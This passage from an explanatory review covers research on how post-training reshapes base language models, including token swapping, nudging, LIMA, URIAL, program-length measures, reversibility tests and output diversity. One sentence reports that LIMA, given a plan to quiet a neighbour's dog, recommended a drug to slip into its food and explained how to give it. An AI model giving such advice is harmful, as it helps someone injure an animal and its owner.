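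| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 4.7% | 31 | 12.7 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 6.5% | 230 | 5.0 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 9.9% | 181 | 32.0 | under 4.5 |

The base model scored as well as the SimpleRL model on AIME 2024 when about 4% of its tokens were replaced with SimpleRL tokens. Matching the stronger DAPO model required replacing 7.8%. Replacing 5–10% of the tokens in an RLVR model's answer with base tokens removed its whole advantage over the base model. On AIME 2025, the SimpleRL model with base tokens scored slightly lower than the base model alone, so mixing tokens from two models may itself lower scores. The base model with SimpleRL tokens scored just over one point higher than the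 SimpleRL model on that test, but the difference could be chance.

Another version of the experiment stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the main model finish alone. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base tokens that spoiled a good solution looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have treated them as equivalent to the main model's choices.

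These experiments are stronger evidence than agreement rates because they test how the changed tokens affect the final answer. They also show that the remaining small differences matter little for accuracy on these problems. But the procedure runs the complete RLVR model at every step to find where it differs from the base model and what it would write instead. The swaps therefore show where in an answer training has its effect, but they don't provide a simpler way to produce that effect. Whether RLVR also gives a model new abilities is a separate question, and answering it requires looking at what the base model can do over many attempts.

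### Nudging a base model when it is unsure

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) looked for a way to find shifted positions with less computation. They compared large base models with their chat versions on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. When Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 10% on mathematics problems, its chat version chose a different token over 90% of the time. Flagging every position where the base model's top token had a probability below 50% caught more than 80% of the shifted positions, and flagged only 11% of all positions. If about 6% of positions are shifted, roughly half of the flagged ones are not, but the rule uses only the base model's probabilities.

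They then needed a source for the replacement words. At shifted positions in Llama 2's answers to mathematics problems, the 70B chat model's choice was in the 7B chat model's top three 83% of the time, which suggested that a small chat model might often be able to supply these words in place of a large one. For OLMo, the figure was only 38%.

In the resulting method, called nudging, the large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below 30% or 40%. The small chat model then supplies one word before the base model continues. The chat model also determines when the answer ends. In one example, a girl eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. On its own, Llama 2 70B added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With nudging, the answer began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct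 total, 6.

The table gives average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, in percent.

| Large base model | Small chat model | Large base alone | Small chat alone | Nudged | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases the small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. For Gemma, 5% was enough to reach 93% of the large chat model's performance, but the 2B chat model alone reached about 75%, which makes the result less impressive. The base models' scores are also artificially low because they had to answer without examples. Three example answers in the prompt raised Gemma 27B's average to 59.8% with no help from a chat model.

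Better evidence comes from a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. The Gemma 27B base model got 6.7% right and the 2B chat model got 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%, more than the 27B chat model's 82.0%. The 2B model could hardly do the task itself, so most of the ability must have come from the base model, even though that model rarely succeeded alone.

In a smaller comparison, nudging also outperformed proxy tuning by about 5 to 10 points, even though proxy tuning reweights every token. Replacing the small Gemma chat model with a larger one made little difference on three of the tests, while using a larger base model helped a lot. The two models don't have to come from the same family. Gemma 27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems with words from Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 48.5% for Llama 2 70B Chat.

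All of this concerns ordinary chat tuning, which mixes SFT and preference tuning. Fei and colleagues leave open how well the method would handle instructions with many parts, or post-training aimed specifically at mathematics or code. The method would also miss DAPO's changes to confident predictions, because it acts only when the base model is unsure.

### Why a few changed tokens can be a complicated change

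Hewitt and colleagues object to treating sparse changes as simple ones. They point out that Llama 2's first choice changed at 22.3% of positions, which is not negligible, and that even a much smaller share of changes could be hard to describe. Their example is a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. In a 40-move game, the engines would differ on only two moves, but those could decide the game. Correcting the weak engine would require knowing which moves to change and what to play instead, and that might take most of the strong engine's skill.

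Nudging answers part of this objection for chat tuning. The base model's uncertainty reveals many of the positions to change, and a much smaller chat model can often supply the words. For RLVR, the replacement tokens in the swapping experiments came from a full-size model. When Ouyang and colleagues used smaller RLVR models to steer a 32B base model, they recovered much less of the gain on AIME than on easier problems. A small model may therefore be unable to supply the difficult choices in a hard proof, even if it can supply a word like "However".

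A small share of tokens can also make a very large difference to the probability of an answer. At Llama 2's rate of 7.8%, an answer of 500 tokens has 39 shifted positions. Suppose the base model gave the chat model's token a probability of 0.05 at each of them. The probability that it would make all 39 choices, given the rest of the text, is

$$0.05^{39}\approx 2\times10^{-51}$$

The result does not depend much on the assumed 0.05. A token outside the top three has a probability of at most 0.25, because three others are at least as likely, and $0.25^{39}$ is still about $3\times10^{-24}$.

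Any particular long text is improbable, even for the model that wrote it, so comparing the two models' probabilities is more informative than looking at the base model's alone. If the chat model gave each of the 39 tokens a probability of 0.8, its probability of choosing all of them would be about $2\times10^{-4}$, around $10^{47}$ times the base model's. The base model might still write an equally good answer by expressing the same content in other words.

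Small changes at many positions add up in the same way. Meng and colleagues use the fact that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each position:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Even a tiny divergence of 0.01 per position adds up to 5 over 500 positions. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two models then averages 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 150. The swapping experiments suggest that such small differences did not matter much for accuracy on AIME, but the counts of near-zero positions could not have shown this.

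Another difficulty is that the researchers tested the base model on text it did not generate. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a plain-language summary by the same team, compares fine-tuning to replacing the planks of the Ship of Theseus one by one until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship, with next-token distributions as the planks. The comparison leaves out the fact that a new token, unlike a new plank, changes every context that follows it.

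Suppose a chat model always answers a certain harmful request with a 100-token refusal that begins with "Sorry", while the base model always begins with "Sure" and complies. If a researcher starts the base model's response with "Sorry", it may well produce the same 99 tokens that follow in the chat model's refusal. The two models would then agree at 99% of positions, even though they respond to the request in opposite ways when left to choose the first token.

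The swapping experiments partly avoid this problem. When the base model was the main model, it wrote most of the text, and the divergence exceeded the threshold at only about 8% of positions with SimpleRL and 12% with DAPO. RLVR's changes are therefore also sparse on text that the base model mostly wrote. But each swap influenced the text that followed, so the base model was then continuing an answer it might not have reached alone.

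## How little information turns a base model into an assistant

Researchers have measured how much someone has to add to a base model to make it act like an assistant, which a count of changed tokens doesn't show. They looked for the smallest set of examples, the shortest prompt or the shortest program that works. The amount needed is often surprisingly small, but it depends heavily on what the assistant has to do.

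### A thousand examples

The best-known early result is LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues made in spring 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They selected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% against GPT-4.

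When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's grades for its answers stayed about the same. But adding just 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse unless it had already learned most of what it needed.

LIMA's 1,000 examples were not enough to make it reliably safe. Only 13 of them dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When a user planned to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

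### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues used only a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every user's message. The text describes a helpful and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. One answer declines to help a user torture a friend who stole money, and offers better advice.

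OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, depth and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 4.33 with URIAL, and 4.47 in its official chat version. The stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. Lin and colleagues warn that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

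These 2023 results have not held up well on newer models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores an answer and then a reply to a follow-up request, each out of 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
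| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored official tuning on the first turn only for the two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by 1.6 with official tuning, so the newer post-training probably added something the prompt does not supply. URIAL's second-turn scores are weak at least partly because all three sample conversations in the prompt stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, although the tuned version still scored 7.73.

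Some of URIAL's success also came from greedy decoding and a mild repetition penalty. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at high temperatures, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. This fits the earlier evidence that part of what tuning does is sharpen a model's probabilities.

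*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model with unlimited computation and the whole fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model. In practice, Zhao and colleagues found that scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. When they gave prompting and fine-tuning the same high-quality examples, their scores were almost identical on the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

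### Answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues removed information from the training data instead of shrinking it. They fine-tuned base models on LIMA's answers with each question replaced by an empty string, so the training data didn't show which answer belonged to which question. They also trained models on a single narrow task. The table gives each model's win rate, in percent, against the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's questions and answers.

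| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA answers without questions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on answers alone came close to full instruction tuning. Fewer than 10% of the answers begin by rephrasing the question, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% with the rephrasing removed, so rephrasing probably doesn't explain the result. The OLMo result also eases the earlier worry about instruction data in Llama 2's pre-training, because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any.

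Hewitt and colleagues explain the result with a ranking test. They took an instruction and two good answers, one written for it and one written for another instruction, and checked which answer had the higher probability under the model after the instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer higher 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would score 50%. Longer texts are less probable, so the models may have ranked some pairs wrongly only because the right answer was longer.

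A base model can therefore give the right answer a higher probability than other answers and still almost never write it. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives the recipe a probability of 0.08%, an answer to some other question 0.02%, and text that isn't an answer at all 99.9%. Multiplying the probabilities of both answers by 100,000 and rescaling all three to sum to 100% gives 79%, 20% and 1%. The model now usually gives the recipe, even though the factor of 100,000 doesn't depend on the question. This is the label-shift formula from the comparison with disease outbreaks, applied to whole answers instead of tokens.

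The single-task results show that this can't be the full explanation. The poetry-trained model gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and won about as often as the base model with three hand-written rules. If training had only added a weight that favoured poems whatever the question, the model would have answered a request for a recipe with a poem. The model trained on mathematics used the style of its training data when a question resembled that data. On most other questions, the only trace of its training was that its answers ended with four hash signs and a number. Only the chess-trained model fits the simple formula, since it answered almost everything with a list of moves.

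Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Mistral 7B scored 6.94 when given URIAL's three answers without their questions, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with both. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, below the 6.52 it scored with no examples. The model evidently uses the link between question and answer when the prompt contains one, but it doesn't need examples to learn that link.

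### Measuring the change in bits

It is hard to compare 1,000 training examples with a prompt or a small set of new parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

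$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pre-trained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The paper plots the best score achieved at each program length, without setting a threshold for "short" or for a good score.

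In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus a file of whatever it needs. Standard software libraries do not count towards its length. The file takes one of three forms:

- For a prompt, the file contains example problems and answers, sometimes with an explanation of the task, which the script places before each test question.
- For fine-tuning, it contains training examples, and the script trains the model on them before the test.
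- For an adapter, a small set of added parameters, it contains the trained values, at 16 bits each or fewer.

The program stores text compressed with the language model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples to which the model assigns high probability therefore take very few bits to store.

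The unadapted base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), OLMo3-32B solved 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised OLMo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43 out of 100.

Most of these bits are ordinary code. The script that runs a base model with no adaptation takes 2,952 bits, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, only 654 bits are left for the examples. The prompt can be this short because it mainly specifies which of the many things the model can do is wanted.

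Prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on some of the data at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Following precise instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, took more information than translation. All three models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores at following such instructions.

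The same measure suggests that post-training makes good performance much easier to reach, as well as somewhat better. For the pre-trained OLMo3-7B, the shortest program found that reached its best GSM8K score was 5 million bits long. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved either model's score. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3. However, both models' post-training data included material from GSM8K's training set, which could explain part of the effect.

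All these lengths are upper bounds. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so shorter ones may exist. The small lengths still show that little information is enough, but the large ones may overstate how much is needed. The 4,358-bit program exists, for example, but SmolLM3 may need less than 6 gigabytes.

These program lengths also apply to one task at a time. An assistant has to do thousands of tasks and pick the right one without being told, so a program that reproduced an entire chat model from its base would be much longer than one that reaches a good score on GSM8K. Developers post-trained the OLMo 3 family on about 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes before compression.

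### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the early evidence looked small because it came from chat. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples $D$,

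$$\text{score}\propto D^{1/b}$$

so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by the same factor. With $b=4$, for example, that factor would be 1.19. The law must fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but they saw no plateau after a few hundred examples.

Their most telling experiment compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on about 1,000 from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. A judge that prefers chatty answers to correct ones could easily have made LIMA and URIAL look closer to finished assistants than they were.

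Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The researchers conclude that post-training improves reasoning, or at least the ability to apply it. The second possibility is compatible with the recalibration hypothesis, because a model that learns to use an ability more reliably may already have had it.

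Their test of new knowledge is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. After they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events more recent than its training data, it answered 65% of direct questions about the events correctly, so fine-tuning can add facts. A version first trained on older data to reason in steps reached 81%. That version was also better at using facts it was given. When the prompt included the event, it answered 71% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 34% for the base model.

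Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that rising scores do not contradict their version of the hypothesis, which concerns how much information is needed to reach a given target score. The last few points may require far more information than the first fifty. Even large fine-tuning datasets are small by their measure. Their mathematics training set of 395,000 examples compresses to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. Storing the fine-tuned version of a 3-billion-parameter model at one bit per parameter would take a hundred times as much space.

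Lambert objects on more practical grounds that a few thousand examples can greatly raise chat benchmark scores, but the gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. This is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. Developers also use much more compute for post-training than they did in 2023. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the pre-training total, and by 2026 single experiments on how to scale up reinforcement learning could use 100,000 GPU hours.

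Heavy computation can add little new information, though. A program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs, and a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. In an earlier Interconnects blog post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert points out that developers once fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now does far better. He takes this as strong support for the view that post-training mostly draws out what is already in the base model.

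Two recent papers try to distinguish training that draws out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Accuracy and loss can improve with more data in both cases, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring, in bits, the useful information that training stores in the parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) restricts how many of an adapter's parameters can change. Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, learned to express emotional distress, a known hidden tendency, when 5% of the adapter's parameters could change. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Yet Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so the test seems to measure how close a behaviour is to what the model already tends to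 do, more than whether the model has the ability.

### Why little information is not a simple reweighting

A short prompt can change a model's outputs in ways that no simple set of output weights can. Suppose a base model answers "Yes" to "Is Paris in France?" with 90% probability and to "Is Rome in France?" with 10% probability. If we add a short instruction at the start to answer every question falsely, and the model follows it perfectly, the two probabilities swap.

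| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Weight of "Yes" relative to "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 90% | 10% | 1/81 |
| Is Rome in France? | 10% | 90% | 81 |

Unlike a fixed weight or a temperature, the prompt can do this because each layer of the network uses attention, which lets later tokens draw on the internal states of earlier ones. The request therefore affects how the model processes the question and every token of the answer.

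As with any pair of models, we can still write the prompted model as a reweighted version of the unprompted one. The prompt is the only new information in the reweighting factors, but computing them requires running the whole network twice, with the prompt and without it. The rule is short only because its program length excludes the base model's billions of parameters, which it needs to compute those factors.

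Conversely, a reweighting can be simple in form and still take a lot of information to specify. A fixed weight for each of 128,000 tokens, stored at 16 bits, takes about 2 million bits, 470 times the length of the program that brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2%.

The success of a short prompt therefore shows that the base model can produce good answers when prompted, without any change to its weights. Adjusting the probabilities it gives without the prompt might not recover the same answers.

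## Whether the change can be undone

A short prompt can make an unchanged base model answer like an assistant. The reverse question is whether the base model's probabilities can be recovered from a chat model, and how simple an operation would do it. Changing the temperature or applying fixed token weights destroys no information, so if chat tuning were mostly a change of this kind, a simple inverse should make the chat model behave like its base model again.

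### Dividing by the weights

To undo a reweighting, we divide each probability by its weight and rescale:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)/w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)/w(x,y')}$$

A fixed weight of 1/20 undoes a fixed weight of 20, and a temperature of $1/T$ undoes a temperature of $T$. Since some set of weights relates any two models, undoing the change is a real test only if the weights are simple enough to work out once and apply everywhere, without running the base model.

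Suppose a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and tuning has the effect of a temperature of 0.25. This raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, which gives 94.05%, 5.88% and 0.07%. Applying a temperature of 4 to the tuned model restores the original probabilities exactly.

Rounding and sampling make the change harder to undo in practice. If software reports whole percentages, the three tokens have 94%, 6% and 0%. Applying a temperature of 4 gives 66.5%, 33.5% and 0%, so the ratio of the first two is almost right, but the third stays at zero. Top-p sampling loses more information because it sets the probability of every excluded token to zero, as the formula in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) shows. With a top-p of 0.9, only the first token would remain here. Someone who could see only text sampled without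 top-p would see the third token about once in 1,400 draws.

A failed attempt to undo the change can therefore reflect missing data. But rounding can make tokens tie and can't reverse their order, so a reversal is good evidence that training did more than change the temperature.

### Predicting ordinary text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF models can still predict text, as base models are trained to do. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with assistants. The tuned models had consistently higher (worse) perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, even on the conversations.

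Sharpening alone could cause this. In the example above, if the base model's probabilities are the true ones, its average loss is 0.90 and the sharpened model's is 1.61. Perplexity doubles from 2.5 to 5.0, but a temperature of 4 would undo the entire increase.

Li and colleagues therefore added a test that depends only on how each model ranks tokens. They used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages whose last word the model must predict, and counted how many wrong guesses each model ranked above the right one.

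| Model | Exact matches | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Changing the temperature cannot repair this loss. At 70B the share of exact matches hardly fell, so the loss there seems to come mostly from how the model ranks the right word when it is not the first choice. Li and colleagues did not fit fixed token weights, so the ranking test does not show whether such weights could repair it.

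Retraining is a harder test of whether tuning changed only the temperature or the token frequencies. Li and colleagues trained the base and tuned models further on text from the same collections, and the tuned models still predicted worse. Changes in temperature or token frequencies should be among the easiest things for such training to learn, so a gap made up only of these should have closed. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover, and longer training might recover it. The tuned models may also have returned to the original base level, since the base models they were compared with had the same extra training.

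The tuned models' confidence also depended on who had written the text. When a tuned model continued its own writing, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model on either its own text or people's. On text by people, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. A temperature high enough to correct a tuned model's confidence on its own text would therefore make it too uncertain on text by people.

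### Sampling from a stated distribution

Another test is to ask a model to behave randomly in a specified way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

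They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A perfect match scores 0 and no overlap scores 1. Always answering A when the target is 70% A scores 0.30. The table gives the average distance over five targets, including a fair coin and an even choice from 1 to 5.

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
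| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable samplers either, and all three did badly on the two uneven five-way targets. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama model did better than its base, at 0.02 against 0.15. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none.

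Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment, which used the same prompt throughout. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's, multiplied the result by a factor $\alpha$, and added it to the base model's parameters. At $\alpha=0$ this gives the base model, at $\alpha=1$ the tuned model, and at $\alpha=1.25$ a model pushed further in the same direction.

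| Average distance at $\alpha$ = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Halving the update removed 64% of the added error for Qwen and 78% for OLMo. Someone who has the base model's parameters can therefore undo the change easily, but doing so alters billions of parameters rather than applying a simple correction to the model's outputs.

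The error in OLMo 2 grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training does not by itself increase the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pre-trained on trillions of extra tokens but not instruction-tuned, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than that of the base model it started from.

Raising the temperature helped little. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's logits for A and B differed by 14.75, when the right difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. Correcting this would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2. By the same calculation, a three-way target would need a temperature of about 7 and a five-way target at least 56. For a fair coin, no finite temperature is enough unless the two logits are already equal.

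Such temperatures would also affect the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 17, a token whose logit is 30 below A's would have 17% of A's probability, and thousands of such tokens would together be far more likely than the two permitted answers. Fixed token weights have a different problem, because B needs more weight when the target for A is 70%, and A needs more weight when the percentages are swapped.

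GPT-4o could still describe the distributions it failed to sample from. When it listed a set of draws in a single response, or stated the probabilities as numbers, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could also write such lists, with an average distance of 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the tuned version. Tuning therefore preserved the ability to describe a distribution but damaged the ability to sample from it one answer at a time.

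The failure matters to researchers who use chat models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and asked it to answer 100 opinion questions as each of them. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking GPT-4o for the distribution of answers in a single request gave a distance of 0.22. In a smaller set of repeated trials, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the distance by only 0.015, while varying the wording and the order of the options reduced it by 0.11.

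### How many continuations remain

The same narrowing appears when nobody has asked for randomness. Yang, Li and Holtzman measure it with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where the entropy of a distribution is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

An even choice among 12 tokens at every step gives a branching factor of 12. If three out of four tokens are certain and the fourth is an even choice between two, the factor is about 1.2.

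Across several tasks, Yang and colleagues found that tuned Llama models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer, the difference could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Yang repeats these results in a 2026 dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*. In one set of models the researchers tested on story writing, the branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, so most of the loss came before preference tuning.

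The branching factor also fell over the course of an answer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced part of a model's own text with random tokens, it jumped and then fell again. Tuned models are therefore not equally sharp in every context, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found on human-written text.

Adjusting the sampling settings can give a base model and a chat model similar scores on a simple measure of variety, even though their answers remain very different. Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For the 70B models, they used a top-p of 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, which made the share of distinct four-token sequences similar, at 49% and 44%. But the RLHF models' most common ten-token sequence for each prompt still appeared in 60% of the answers on average. When the prompt asked for the differences between Python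 and JavaScript, nearly all the answers shared several long passages in the same order and differed in the text between them.

The chat template also contributes to the narrowing. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that answers to open-ended requests stayed similar even at high temperatures, and that removing the template's structure generally made them more varied. Part of the loss of variety therefore depends on the template in the prompt, which a single correction to the model's outputs would not account for.

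### Whether the lost variety was worth having

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss is an improvement. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were 11 times as long, and the average word overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

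Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content in the base model's answers that the chat model's lacked. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly contained points that were also in the chat answer. A base answer usually gave either a yes or a no, whereas a chat answer usually presented both sides. They describe this as a shift from variety across answers to variety within one answer.

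This is a good defence of the chat model as an assistant, but it does not make the change reversible. Suppose a base model answers yes 60% of the time and no 40%, and the chat model always explains both views. A reader of the chat model's answers learns both views but can't work out the 60/40 split.

Lake and colleagues also tried to imitate the chat model by prompting the base model. The best prompt included similar questions with the chat model's answers, plus a summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. On the open-ended questions, the base model's answers then had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's, compared with 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favours the base model, because its figures are for the best of five attempts and the chat model's are averages. The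 summary also gave the base model much of the content of the chat model's answer. More importantly, the experiment tested whether the base model can imitate the chat model, so it can't show that the base model's probabilities survive in the chat model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested how much of the loss of variety comes from removing errors. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how different the answers were in meaning, first among all 16 and then among only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss is real narrowing rather than the removal of errors.

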